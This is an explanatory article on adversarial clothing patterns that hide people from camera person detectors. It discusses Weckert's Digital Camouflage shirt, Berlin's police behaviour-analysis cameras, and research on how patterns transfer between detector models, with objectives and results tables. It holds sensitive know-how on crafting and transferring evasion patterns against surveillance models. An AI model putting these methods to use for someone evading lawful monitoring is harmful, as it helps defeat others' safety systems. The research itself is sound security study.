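# Black-box access asymmetry between surveillance evaders and system operators

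## What can the evader and the operator each see?

Camera analytics software automatically finds people in surveillance video and follows them from frame to frame. Depending on the product, it then compares their faces with stored ones or classifies what they are doing. Evaders try to keep the software from detecting or identifying them by wearing patterned clothing, makeup or masks. The operator, such as a police force or a shop, runs the cameras and holds the footage. It often buys the software from a vendor, which builds and trains it. The operator can watch the software work on everyone who walks past, but the evader usually cannot test it even once and has to design a disguise against a different model and hope it also works on the operator's.

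The artist Simon Weckert addressed this problem in 2026 with a shirt called Digital Camouflage. Its blurry green and pink blotches form an adversarial pattern, a printed design optimised to make a model err. Weckert made it against YOLO, a family of open-source models that can detect people by drawing a box around each person in an image and giving the box a confidence score. In Dezeen's *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance*, Weckert described repeatedly testing a pattern on YOLO, reading the wearer's score and changing the pattern until the score was low.

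The shirt does work against detectors like YOLO, at least in demonstrations. The reporter for 404 Media's *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras* stood before a camera and saw a green box with the word "PERSON" on the screen. The box vanished when the reporter held up the shirt and returned when the reporter lowered it. A Gizmodo reporter got the same result with a similar detector that runs in a web browser. Weckert (2026) adds in *Digital Camouflage* that results vary with the model, distance, angle and light.

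Weckert then wore the shirt at Kottbusser Tor, a roundabout and underground station in Berlin where the police have put up 30 cameras at 15 sites, according to *So erkennen die neuen KI-Kameras am Kriminalitätshotspot Kottbusser Tor Gewalt* (Siebert, 2026). *KI-Videoüberwachung in Berlin* (Fleckenstein, 2026) ran a photograph of the visit in August, with a caption saying the artist had tricked the AI. That AI was YOLO, not the police software, which did not begin test runs until 6 October and started continuous operation on 28 October or in early November, depending on the newspaper. Weckert makes no claim about the police system and writes that "no one outside can verify" how a deployed government system would react.

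Weckert's page also calls the manufacturer secret, but this is now partly out of date. The police chose the software from five bidders on 26 May and at first withheld the winner's name. In July they confirmed to Schwarzbeck (2026), in *Adesso SE baut Verhaltensscanner für die Polizei*, that the contract had gone to Adesso SE, an IT group from Dortmund. The model is still unidentified, because Adesso may buy in software from other European makers. One candidate is Staige, a video-analysis firm in which Adesso holds shares. A regulator could in principle test the system on the public's behalf. However, *Die Möglichkeit der anonymen Nutzung des öffentlichen Raums verschwindet* (Kurz, 2026) reports that Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, criticises the project but is sceptical of compulsory checks by her own office.

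### From camera to alert

Analytics software typically works in stages. A person detector returns scored boxes for each frame, and the software discards every box that scores below a threshold. A tracker then links boxes in successive frames into one path, so that a figure in frame 1 and frame 200 counts as the same person. Many trackers continue a path across a few frames in which the detector misses the person, so one missed frame rarely helps an evader.

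After tracking, some products recognize faces and others analyze behaviour. A face recognizer turns the face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares it with the embeddings of stored faces. Behaviour analysis software classifies movements. Both produce another score, and if it passes another threshold, the software raises an alert, which a person then reviews.

Berlin uses behaviour analysis. *Was man zum Verhaltensscanner in Berlin wissen sollte* (Schwarzbeck, 2026) explains that the software lays a kind of stick figure over each person, describes poses and movements as vectors, and compares these with its training data. It also analyses the whole image to judge the context. When the software finds it sufficiently probable that a scene is relevant to the police, a monitor in the control room switches on, and the officer on duty decides whether to ignore the scene or send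 a patrol. *Verdrängung der Schwächsten* (Baack and Schwarzbeck, 2026) reports that the software currently looks only for movements that suggest an assault and for people lying on the ground.

A pattern like Weckert's acts at the start of this path. If the detector draws no box around the wearer, the tracker has nothing to link and the later stages have nobody to analyse. Whether that holds at Kottbusser Tor depends on a design choice that the police have not explained. Some pose software places a stick figure only inside a box that a person detector has drawn. Other pose software looks for elbows, knees and shoulders across the whole picture and then joins them into figures, so there is no box for the shirt to suppress.

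Makeup or a mask acts later, on the face recognizer. The system still detects and tracks the wearer, but the face's embedding moves too far from the stored one to match. Such a disguise would have little effect in Berlin, because the Berliner describes the technology as sorting behaviour without necessarily matching anyone against a database, and the stick figures leave out face, skin colour and tattoos. That may change, because German authorities also plan systems for railway stations and city centres that would compare every face with a list.

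Neither kind of disguise does much to fool the police officer at the end of the process. The officer sees the clear image as well as the stick figure, and can easily spot a bright green and pink shirt.

### Three levels of access

How well an evader can prepare depends on what the target model gives back to them.

White-box access means having the model itself, including its weights, the numbers set during training. The evader can run the model as often as they like and compute its gradient, which shows how to change the colour slightly at each point of the pattern to lower the person score. Improving a pattern is then a matter of computing time. Weckert had white-box access to YOLO because anyone can download it.

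Someone with query access can submit images to a model and see its output, but does not have the model itself. Companies that sell face matching over the internet give their customers this kind of access. The customer gets a score for each image, or sometimes only a yes or no. An evader can work towards a lower score by trial and error, but this takes many submissions, each may cost money, and the company can notice a series of near-identical pictures.

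In the transfer-only case, the evader gets no feedback from the target. They develop the attack on a surrogate model they have and rely on transfer, where an attack made on one model also works on another. A collapsing score shows that the surrogate fails, but this is evidence about the target only to the extent that the two models fail in the same ways. Weckert was in this position at Kottbusser Tor, and people who buy the shirt usually are too. An evader can sometimes get out of it, for example by extracting the model from a camera of the same type.

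A pattern that does transfer can also stop doing so without notice. In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) sees no reason to trust such clothing without serious testing, and adds that a new version of the software may undo the effect even after testing. Someone with query access could repeat the test after an update, but a passer-by would not know that the software had changed.

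### Why a passer-by learns almost nothing

Walking past a camera is like querying the system with an image, except that the score goes to the operator. The evader can observe only whether anybody comes to stop them, which is a very poor substitute for seeing the score.

In *Kreisverkehr der Kontrolle*, Schwarzbeck (2026) describes a scene witnessed the day after the launch ceremony. In a small crowd around a man selling medicines, one man shoved a woman by the shoulder and she tried to fend off his arm, roughly the kind of movement the software is meant to detect. Officers came out of the police station towards the group, then turned off, got into a van and drove away. From the pavement, the reporter could not tell why the police did not intervene. The scene may have been outside the cameras' view or too dark, the software may have rated it harmless, or the officer on duty may have dismissed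 an alert.

For someone in a patterned shirt the silence carries even less information, because most people whom the software detects perfectly well are never stopped either. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how little. Suppose an evader thinks it equally likely that the shirt always works on the local cameras and that it never does. Suppose also that an alert leads to a stop for one in every thousand passers-by whom the software detects, and for none whom it misses. After 100 walks without a stop, the probability that the shirt works is

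0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.999^100) ≈ 0.525.

After a hundred uneventful walks, the evader's confidence in the evasion method has risen from 50 per cent to about 52.5 per cent. Someone with query access to the same detector could find out whether the method works by testing a few photographs.

An evader whom an officer searches at Kottbusser Tor cannot infer that the software picked them out. Police have banned knives and other weapons in that zone and may check people there without any specific cause.

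### What the operator sees

The operator receives every frame from every camera, so it may see an evader from several angles and distances, possibly on many days. If the software keeps scores and logs, the operator can look up what was detected and when. It can also rerun stored video through a newer model, change the camera angle or the threshold, or replace the whole product. In Berlin, the police used a calibration phase to set up camera angles and coverage, and they chose the software after running their own validation test.

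The operator can run experiments too. The launch at Kottbusser Tor included a staged fight, which officers saw as a clear image in the control room. The police could repeat this with one of Weckert's shirts, which are on public sale, and choose the distance and lighting. They can therefore test the evader's pattern on the real system, while the evader has only a stand-in.

The operator's alert log has no entry for a person the detector missed, because the software only raises alerts about people it detects. The evader still appears in the video, but nothing marks where, so the operator can find them only if an officer happens to be watching or a second model that does not fail in the same way detects them.

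The other gap is organisational, because the operator often does not own the model. The Berlin police hold the footage, while Adesso or one of its suppliers holds the software. The Fraunhofer IOSB, a research institute, develops the similar systems that police run in Mannheim and Hamburg. A police force may know that a certain shirt defeats its cameras but be unable to correct the model itself. Berlin's police law does allow the force to give private firms footage for training, in some cases without anonymising it (Reuter, 2026, *Berliner Verhaltensscanner sollen Privatfirmen mit Echtdaten füttern*).

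### Attack success rate and the threshold

Researchers usually measure an evader's chances with the attack success rate: the share of test images or video frames in which the target model errs as intended. For a pattern that should hide a person from a detector, with a threshold *t*, it is

attack success rate = (frames in which the person scores below *t*) / (all frames that show the person).

The threshold is part of the rate's definition, so the same shirt and the same film can produce very different rates. In an invented example, a detector gives a person in a patterned shirt scores of 0.05, 0.12, 0.18, 0.22, 0.28, 0.34, 0.41, 0.47, 0.56 and 0.71 across ten frames. In a plain shirt, the same person scores 0.45 in one frame and more than 0.6 in the other nine. The detector also scores ten things in the scene that are not people, such as bins and posters, at 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.11, 0.13,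 0.15, 0.19, 0.27, 0.33 and 0.52.

| Threshold | Patterned shirt: frames missed | Plain shirt: frames missed | Objects boxed as people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.25 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 0.10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

With the same shirt and the same model, the attack success rate is 80 per cent at a threshold of 0.50 and 10 per cent at 0.10. At 0.50 the detector also misses the plain shirt once, so the pattern accounts for only seven of the eight misses. A published rate is hard to interpret without its threshold and a plain-clothes comparison.

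An operator who suspects evasion could therefore lower the threshold, but the last column shows that this also increases false detections. In the example, seven of ten bins and posters now count as people, and the later stages have to process them. Lowering the alert threshold further down the path has the same drawback. At a hearing in Berlin's parliament, a representative of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, pointed to a relatively high number of false alarms in Hamburg and Mannheim, where according to Berlinboxx the software had trouble telling an attack from a hug. Every false alarm takes up an officer's attention, so operators cannot lower the thresholds very far.

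Per-frame rates also overstate how well the evader stays hidden. Someone crossing a square appears in hundreds of frames, and in the example the detector still finds the patterned shirt in two frames out of ten at the highest threshold. If frames were independent, a shirt that evades detection in 80 per cent of frames would stay hidden through ten frames in a row only about 11 per cent of the time (0.8^10). Neighbouring frames resemble each other, so the true figure would probably be higher. The operator, unlike the evader, can also look up how many detections the tracker needs before it starts a path.

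## Why does a pattern made against one model fool another?

Weckert's pattern, made against YOLO, can still work on the Berlin police's cameras if their detector responds to some of the same image features as YOLO. Its chance of working depends on how the evader makes it and how much the two models have in common.

### What the evader minimises

Making an adversarial pattern resembles training a model, except that the model's weights stay fixed and the optimiser changes the pixels of the pattern. In its general form, the task is to find the pattern *P* that makes this sum as small as possible:

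(1/K) · Σₖ E[ mₖ(x, τ(P)) ] + α · N(P) + β · V(P)

Software pastes the pattern onto the people in a photograph *x*, and mₖ is the highest person score that surrogate detector *k* then gives anywhere in the picture. Only the highest score counts, because one box above the threshold is enough for a detection. Here τ is a random change to the pattern's appearance, such as a rotation or a shift in brightness, and E is the average over many photographs and changes. This is meant to make the pattern work on different people, in different poses and light. The sum over *k* averages over all K surrogates.

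The other two terms keep the pattern printable. N(P), the non-printability score, adds up how far each pixel's colour is from the nearest colour a printer can produce. V(P), the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is low for smooth blotches and high for fine noise, which a distant camera would blur away. The weights α and β set how much these two terms count relative to the person score.

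Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) used this objective with a single surrogate in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* to make a 40-centimetre patch against YOLOv2, an early version of Weckert's detector. In digital tests at a threshold of 0.4, YOLOv2 still found 26 per cent of the people it had found without a patch. With a patch of random noise, it found 87 per cent, so covering part of the body explains little of the effect.

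The score that the patch was optimised to lower also mattered. YOLOv2 gives each box one score for containing any object and another for each class of object. When the researchers minimised the product of the object score and the "person" score, one patch ended up looking like a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 detected it as one. They noted that such a patch transfers less well to detectors whose training data lack that class. Minimising the object score alone avoided this problem and hid people better, but the patches still did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a quite different design. They suggested optimising against several architectures at once.

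Later designs cover whole garments. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) describes two ways to make them, by printing a patch repeatedly on cloth or by optimising a texture on a 3D model of the clothes. *AdvTiles* (2026) builds the texture from separately adjustable tiles, because a pattern optimised as one piece can lose its effect when folds or obstacles hide part of it.

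### What models have in common

Most research on why attacks transfer uses image classifiers, which assign a whole image to a category, and small pixel changes rather than printed clothes. In that setting, two models need little in common for an attack to transfer. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow divided 50,000 images of handwritten digits into five separate sets and trained one model on each. For neural networks, at least 49 per cent of the images altered to fool one model also fooled another trained on a different set. For logistic regression, a simple linear method, the figure was above 94 per cent.

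Transfer between different techniques varied much more. A neural network misclassified between 0.8 and 38 per cent of the images, depending on which model the researchers had made them on, and a decision tree misclassified between 47 and 89 per cent. Sharing a task therefore produces some transfer, but the amount varies widely. Digits are also an easy case, since the images are tiny and the changes were large.

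Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that attacks transfer because models trained on similar data tend to learn similar fragile features. They define a feature as any number that a model can compute from an image *x*. If *y* is +1 for one category and −1 for the other, a feature *f* is useful when *y·f(x)* is positive on average, because it then helps tell the categories apart. A useful feature is robust if it remains useful after an attacker makes the worst small change allowed, and fragile if it does not. For a person detector, a head above two shoulders might be a robust feature, while a faint regularity in the texture of clothes might be a fragile one. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so models learn both kinds, and an attack on fragile features that two models share will work on both.

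"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019) tested whether fragile features carry real information. The researchers changed each photograph in a training set slightly until a classifier put it in a wrong category, then labelled it with that category. To a person, the photographs look mislabelled. Yet a new network trained only on them correctly classified 63 per cent of normal test images from CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, so guessing would give 10 per cent. Ordinary training gives 95 per cent. In a harder version, all images from the same true category were given the same wrong label, so the visible features pointed consistently to the wrong answer. The network still reached 44 per cent, so the tiny changes must have contained information that also holds for real images.

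Ilyas and colleagues then trained five network designs on the harder set. The designs that learned most from it were fooled most often by adversarial images made against the original classifier, as the explanation predicts. Five designs are a small sample, though, and Preetum Nakkiran has built adversarial images that do not transfer and from which a network learns nothing useful, so some attacks apparently exploit quirks of a single model.

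This explanation applies less clearly to a shirt. The definition of a fragile feature assumes a small change, but Weckert's blotches are large and bright, and the teddy bear patch relied on something a person could recognise. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that fragile features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones, which would make this difference matter less.

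In *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue that different models all struggle with images unlike their training data, so an attack should transfer better if it moves an image away from what its category normally looks like. They adjusted a surrogate so that its gradients pointed in that direction, and the attacks transferred better. The direction seems to matter, because a patch of random noise is also unfamiliar but barely affected YOLOv2.

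### Aligned gradients

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, turned the idea of similarity into something measurable. Suppose an evader makes a change of size ε in the direction that most increases the surrogate's error. If the target model behaves roughly linearly over that distance, its error increases by about

ε · (length of the target's gradient) · cos θ,

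where θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. With white-box access the evader can use the target's own gradient, so the cosine is 1. On a surrogate with a cosine of 0.4, the same effort achieves 40 per cent as much.

The formula also contains the length of the target's gradient, which measures how sensitive the target is to any change. In tests on handwritten digits and Android malware, Demontis and colleagues found that simpler versions of a model had shorter gradients and were harder to fool. Simpler models also made better surrogates, because their error changes smoothly and depends less on the particular training data. On the digits, this held even when the surrogate had a fifth of the training data. The cosine tracked transfer well. An evader cannot calculate it without the target's gradient, but a vendor can calculate it by comparing its own detector with YOLO and other public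 models.

In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) separated the factors that make gradients align. They trained 60 deepfake detectors, which classify pictures of faces as real or manipulated, by combining six backbones (the network designs that extract features), two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. They then compared pairs that differed in one respect at a time. AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, succeeded 22 percentage points more often when surrogate and target shared a backbone. The other attack optimised each change over small random rotations, shifts and rescalings. Its success rate rose most with shared pretraining, by 21 points, and rose by 19 points with shared training data.

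The second attack is closer to how people make clothing patterns, which suggests that the target's training data matter to an evader at least as much as its architecture. Public data help the evader because many vision models are first trained on the same image collections.

Average transfer between the 60 detectors was low, at 7 per cent for AutoAttack and 20 per cent for the other attack. But when Mamede and colleagues counted how often at least one attack from any sufficiently different surrogate fooled the target, the rate was 64 per cent. That count allows 60 to 80 attempts per image, and only someone who can see the target's output knows which attempt succeeded.

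### Several surrogates at once

An evader who cannot find the right surrogate can optimise against many. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares this to training a model. An attack optimised on a few surrogates may fit their peculiarities, just as a model trained on a few examples may fit theirs. The paper defines the transferability error as the average loss that the best possible attack would cause over all models of a kind, minus the average loss that the evader's attack causes. It proves an upper limit on this error that shrinks roughly as 1/√K, where K is the number of surrogates. The limit is looser when the surrogates are complex or depend on one another, so ten near-copies of YOLO are much less useful than ten different detectors.

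Tests of the theory used 54 small classifiers, with up to 18 at a time as surrogates against a larger network, and success rose with the number of surrogates. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) derives a similar limit using different mathematics. In their basic form, both results cover unseen models of the same kind as the surrogates, and a deployed detector may not be of that kind.

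Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured the gain on a larger scale in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. They used between 1 and 64 classifiers as surrogates and attacked seven others with different designs. The success rate followed the formula

attack success rate = a · log K + c,

so each doubling of the number of surrogates added about the same number of percentage points. The constants *a* and *c* differed between targets. This cannot continue indefinitely, because a rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. Their theory assumes that surrogates and targets are independent draws from one population, and they point out that their own models were not, since all had learned from the ImageNet photo collection.

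One study found that adding surrogate models can backfire. When the gradients of many surrogates were simply averaged, they increasingly cancelled out, until the optimiser had almost no direction to follow. Methods that look for directions the models share avoided this.

Conflicts between surrogate models are worse for printed patterns, because the limited area and colours make it harder to satisfy every model. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore choose surrogates by the cosine similarity of their gradients. They avoid detectors that are too similar, which add little, and ones that are too different, which pull the pattern in opposite directions. When they gave an earlier multi-model method very different surrogates, its patterns transferred worse than those of a method that used one model. Their own method rotates conflicting gradients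 towards each other before combining them, and it beat earlier methods in simulation and in physical tests.

### A worked example with linear detectors

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. Every detector is linear: it multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Each detector's list of weights has length 1, and any two detectors have cosine similarity *r*. The evader makes a pattern of size 1 that lowers the average score of K surrogates as much as possible. The score of an unseen detector then falls by

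r√K / √(1 + (K − 1)r).

The best pattern points opposite to the sum of the K surrogates' weights. This sum has length √(K + K(K − 1)r), and its dot product with the unseen detector's weights is Kr. Dividing the dot product by the length gives the formula. The table uses r = 0.4. In its last column, the operator has retrained the detector, which reduces the detector's similarity to every surrogate to 0.3.

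| Surrogates | Fall in the surrogates' scores | Fall in an unseen detector's score | The same after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| 11 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| 14 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Unlimited | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.47 |

With one surrogate, the evader measures a fall of 1.00 on their own computer but gets 0.40 on the target. As they add surrogates, the fall measured at home shrinks and the fall on the target grows, so the home result becomes a better guide to the target. Both figures approach √0.4 ≈ 0.63, and the fall on the target cannot exceed that however many surrogates the evader uses.

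The ceiling exists because each detector's weights consist of a part common to all detectors and a private part. Attacking many surrogates averages out the private parts, leaving a pattern that acts only on the common part. In Ilyas and colleagues' terms, the common part would be the features that all the models learned from similar data.

Suppose a person in plain clothes scores 0.60 above the threshold. The evader needs fourteen surrogates, since thirteen lower the score by just under 0.60. After retraining, the ceiling on the reduction is 0.3/√0.4 ≈ 0.47, so no number of surrogates is enough. Instead of retraining, the operator could lower the threshold by 0.04. The score would then have to fall by 0.64, just beyond the original ceiling, but the operator would get more false detections.

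The evader can get past the ceiling in two ways. One is to enlarge the pattern, since its effect grows in proportion to its size. After retraining, it would have to be more than a quarter larger than before, and a garment's surface is limited. The other is to find surrogates that resemble the target but not one another. If each has a similarity of 0.4 to the target but only 0.2 to the others, four of them lower the target's score by 0.63, as much as an unlimited number did before. In the theory of Yao and colleagues, this is why diverse surrogates help.

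### Where real networks differ

Some real models are more alike than others. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports strong transfer between closely related models, such as small and large versions of the same network design. In the linear example, a pattern made against one surrogate with a similarity of 0.7 to the target lowers the target's score by 0.70, more than a pattern made against any number of surrogates with a similarity of 0.4. An evader who learns which family of models a vendor uses may therefore gain more than one who collects dozens of unrelated detectors.

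A deep network's gradient, unlike a linear detector's, also changes as the attack alters the image, so two models' gradients may align at the start of an attack and diverge later. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) examined this for attacks that randomly resize the image at each step. In all eight pairs of models, gradient alignment at the unaltered image did not help predict whether resizing would change the outcome for a given image. Measurements at every step of the attack were more informative.

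In a deep network, optimising for longer can also fit the pattern more closely to the surrogate without making it work better on other models. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024) show in *S4ST* that a plain attack quickly makes the surrogate's internal features diverge from those of other models, and that rescaling the image during the attack counteracts this better than other simple transformations. They attribute this to nearly all vision models being trained on randomly rescaled pictures, which gives them a shared tendency that an attack can exploit. Similarity inside the networks is a less reliable guide to whether an attack will transfer. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) trained ten identical networks from different random starting points. Attacks on the input pixels worked almost as well on the other networks, while attacks on the internal layers mostly did not.

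Retraining is the largest complication for the operator. Whether it moves the target away from the evader's surrogates depends on which surrogates the evader has, though the example assumes that it always does. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared where classifiers are sensitive to attack. Similarity was close to zero between ordinary classifiers, and between ordinary and adversarially trained ones, but consistently positive among adversarially trained classifiers, even when their architectures differed. Attacks transferred in the same pattern. Among the adversarially trained classifiers, a plain attack did about as well as the best specialised transfer method in the comparison.

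A plausible explanation in *Defense That Attacks* is that adversarial training makes models concentrate on the same meaningful regions of an image, while ordinary models rely more on narrow details particular to each model. Hardening a detector could therefore protect it from a shirt made on ordinary YOLO models but leave it more exposed to one made on hardened surrogates. The experiments tested pixel changes on classifiers, so the size of the effect for person detectors and printed clothing is uncertain. An evader can adversarially train a public detector at home, but cannot tell whether this makes it more like the operator's model without access to that model.

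## How well do clothing patterns transfer between person detectors?

In simulations, clothing patterns made against one open detector hide people from some unseen detectors almost as well as from the original, but do nothing against others. There is much less evidence from printed garments filmed and tested on detectors the pattern was not made for. The best result so far is an outfit that hid its wearer from four unseen detectors in 63 to 84 per cent of video frames, but the researchers give no comparison with plain clothes.

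### Early patterns on newer detectors

Researchers still use three older designs as benchmarks. The first is the 2019 patch by Thys and colleagues. The second is a 2020 adversarial T-shirt by Kaidi Xu and colleagues, who modelled how the fabric deforms as the wearer moves. The third is a 2022 texture by Zhanhao Hu and colleagues that repeats across a whole garment, so that part of it faces the camera from any side. All three teams released patterns made against YOLOv2, so others can test the same patterns on later models.

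Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, put the three patterns on simulated people in scenes from roadside cameras. YOLOv2 missed the wearer in 53 per cent of images with the Thys patch, 50 per cent with the T-shirt pattern and 40 per cent with the texture. With controls of plain white, grey or random noise in the same place, it missed 13 to 17 per cent. Faster R-CNN missed 26, 25 and 20 per cent with the three patterns, and about 6 per cent with the controls. The patterns were therefore roughly half as effective against Faster R-CNN as against YOLOv2.

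The patterns did much worse against the smallest versions of YOLOv8, YOLOv10 and YOLOv12, which date from 2023 to 2025 and still detected 92 to 97 per cent of the wearers. Huang and colleagues give no plain-clothes figure for this test, so the detectors might have missed some of the remaining wearers even without the patterns.

Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) got a better result for the 2022 texture in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, using a version made against YOLOv3. In their simulated videos, YOLOv3 missed the wearer in 81 per cent of frames and YOLOv8 in 55 per cent. Deformable DETR, which has little in common with YOLO, missed the wearer in 86 per cent. The two tests used different surrogates, camera angles and thresholds, any of which could explain the different results for YOLOv8.

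### Digital transfer between families

Person detectors differ in how they produce bounding boxes. YOLO, YOLOX and SSD are one-stage detectors, which predict all boxes in a single pass. Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, first proposes regions that might contain an object, then classifies them. DETR and Deformable DETR are transformers, which use attention to relate parts of the image to one another.

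Huang and colleagues made a new pattern of their own against each of five detectors and tried each pattern on the others, in simulation.

| Pattern made on | Target | People missed |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | YOLOv2 | 87% |
| Deformable DETR | YOLO models | 74–75% |
| YOLO models | Deformable DETR | 16–62% |
| YOLO models | Faster R-CNN | 4–30% |

The last range starts at 3.81 per cent. Faster R-CNN missed a larger share of people than that when they wore a blank white patch, so at least one of these patterns apparently had no effect on it. Elsewhere in the paper, a pattern made on YOLOv2 reaches 79 per cent on Faster R-CNN. This contradicts the matrix, and the paper gives no reason for the difference. The lower range fits better with what other groups have found for this detector.

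Patterns transfer more easily in one direction than the other between YOLO and Deformable DETR. Huang and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the two kinds of model produce boxes and what their training rewards. The approximation by Demontis and colleagues suggests that the length of the target model's gradient may also matter, because it changes when the two models swap roles, while the angle between their gradients stays the same. If YOLO models are more sensitive to any change in the image, patterns will transfer to them more easily than from them.

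Results from Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, support the same conclusion. Their patch, TriPatch, lowers the person score, shifts the boxes away from the person and disrupts the step in which a detector discards duplicate boxes. They trained one patch against each of eight detectors and tested every patch on all eight. They measured mean average precision (mAP), which combines how many people a detector finds with how many of its boxes are correct, over all thresholds. A score of 100 means the detector does as well as it did without a patch, so lower scores are better for the evader.

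The paper's text and the labels on its results table disagree about which axis shows the target detector. According to the text, Faster R-CNN is the hardest target, with an mAP of 28 to 44 on a standard set of pedestrian photographs (INRIA), whichever model the patch was trained on. YOLOv2 is the easiest, at about 1 or less. If the table's labels are right instead, a patch trained on YOLOv2 would almost blind every detector, including Faster R-CNN, and would work better on most of them than on YOLOv2 itself, which is hard to believe. If the text is right, the operator's choice of detector matters more than the evader's choice of training model.

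Detector size also matters within a family. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) built a patch from superpixels, blocks of uniform colour that survive when the image shrinks. They trained it on YOLOv2 and pasted it onto people in the INRIA photographs, then did the same with the Thys patch and a patch of random noise for comparison. The table gives average precision (AP), again scaled so that the same detector scores 100 without a patch.

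| Target | Random noise | Thys patch | Superpixel patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 (surrogate) | 92 | 25 | 22 |
| YOLOv5n (smallest) | 92 | 35 | 27 |
| YOLOv5s | 94 | 33 | 38 |
| YOLOv5m | 97 | 74 | 62 |
| YOLOv5l | 86 | 75 | 68 |
| YOLOv5x (largest) | 88 | 81 | 78 |
| Faster R-CNN | 95 | 73 | 69 |
| DETR | 78 | 51 | 49 |

The five YOLOv5 models share a design and differ mainly in size. Both patches are nearly as effective on the two smallest as on YOLOv2, but on the largest the Thys patch is only 8 points more effective than random noise. The largest YOLOv5 is harder to fool than Faster R-CNN, so an evader cannot assume that a model from the surrogate's own family will be easy to fool.

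Matching the surrogate's backbone to the target's may not help much either. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) found that attacks built on such surrogates did not reliably transfer better, whereas Mamede and colleagues found a clear benefit for deepfake detectors. The survey's experiments also showed that newer detector designs resist attacks better, and that a detector's robustness to white-box attacks does not predict its robustness to transferred ones.

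Zhou and colleagues' own design, which covers a shirt, trousers and a hat, did best in simulation. They optimised it over whole walking sequences instead of single images, using a cloth simulator to make the garments crease and swing. Their only surrogate was YOLOv3. Unseen detectors missed the wearer in 85 per cent (YOLOX) to 95 per cent (YOLOv8) of frames. Zhou's group did not test the design on Faster R-CNN, the detector on which other groups' patterns did worst.

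*AdvTiles* reports an average success rate of 86.2 per cent across detectors that include a 2026 version of YOLO and two transformers. The method optimises its texture on the scores of the detector it attacks, so this average does not measure transfer and probably describes an evader with white-box access.

A similar doubt applies to the shirt in *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). It looks like an ordinary black T-shirt until heating pads warm the dye to about 30 °C, which reveals the pattern within 50 seconds. The heat also forms shapes that confuse detectors using infrared cameras. In digital tests with ordinary photographs, the pattern removed 54 per cent of YOLOv3's detections, 50 per cent of YOLOv5's, 47 per cent of Faster R-CNN's and 38 per cent of DETR's.

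Long and colleagues do not name the model they used to make the visible pattern, so at least one of these four figures may be a white-box result. They also fine-tuned all four detectors on the INRIA training photographs and trained the pattern on INRIA photographs. An evader would rarely have the operator's training images.

### Printed garments on unseen detectors

A pattern loses some of its effect when printed, even when the evader has the target model. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes clothes made from printed fabric and aluminium film to fool systems that combine an ordinary and a thermal camera. Against the detectors used to optimise the pattern, the average success rate was 99.6 per cent in simulation and 71.0 per cent with the real clothes.

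Zhou and colleagues did the most informative test of printed clothes on unseen models. They filmed a wearer indoors and outdoors from a height of 2.5 to 3 metres, starting 3 metres away, in clips of about three seconds. They ran the same clips through all five detectors. The table shows the share of frames in which each detector missed the wearer.

| Detector | Simulated outfit | Printed outfit |
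|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (surrogate) | 94.7% | 86.2% |
| YOLOv8 | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| YOLOX | 84.8% | 80.9% |
| SSD | 87.7% | 69.6% |
| Deformable DETR | 91.1% | 62.8% |

The printed outfit lost 4 to 11 points on the three YOLO-type detectors, 18 on SSD and 28 on Deformable DETR. Among the unseen models, Deformable DETR was easier to fool than SSD or YOLOX in simulation but the hardest on film. An evader who tests a pattern against several detectors on a computer may therefore misjudge which ones it will fool in the street.

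Bagley and colleagues found that physical transfer failed, and write that their results on unseen models were "not good enough to be reported". In the physical tests they did report, they showed the patches on a screen in front of life-size cardboard cut-outs in a laboratory, which kept the pose, light and position the same for every patch. The superpixel patch mostly beat the Thys patch in this set-up, at distances of 2 to 9 metres.

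Pattern size may explain part of the contrast with Zhou and colleagues' results, since their outfit covers most of the body. When they left out the hat, the printed outfit's success rate on YOLOv3 fell from 86 to 62 per cent. They suggest that the head is an important cue for detectors, and a chest patch leaves it uncovered.

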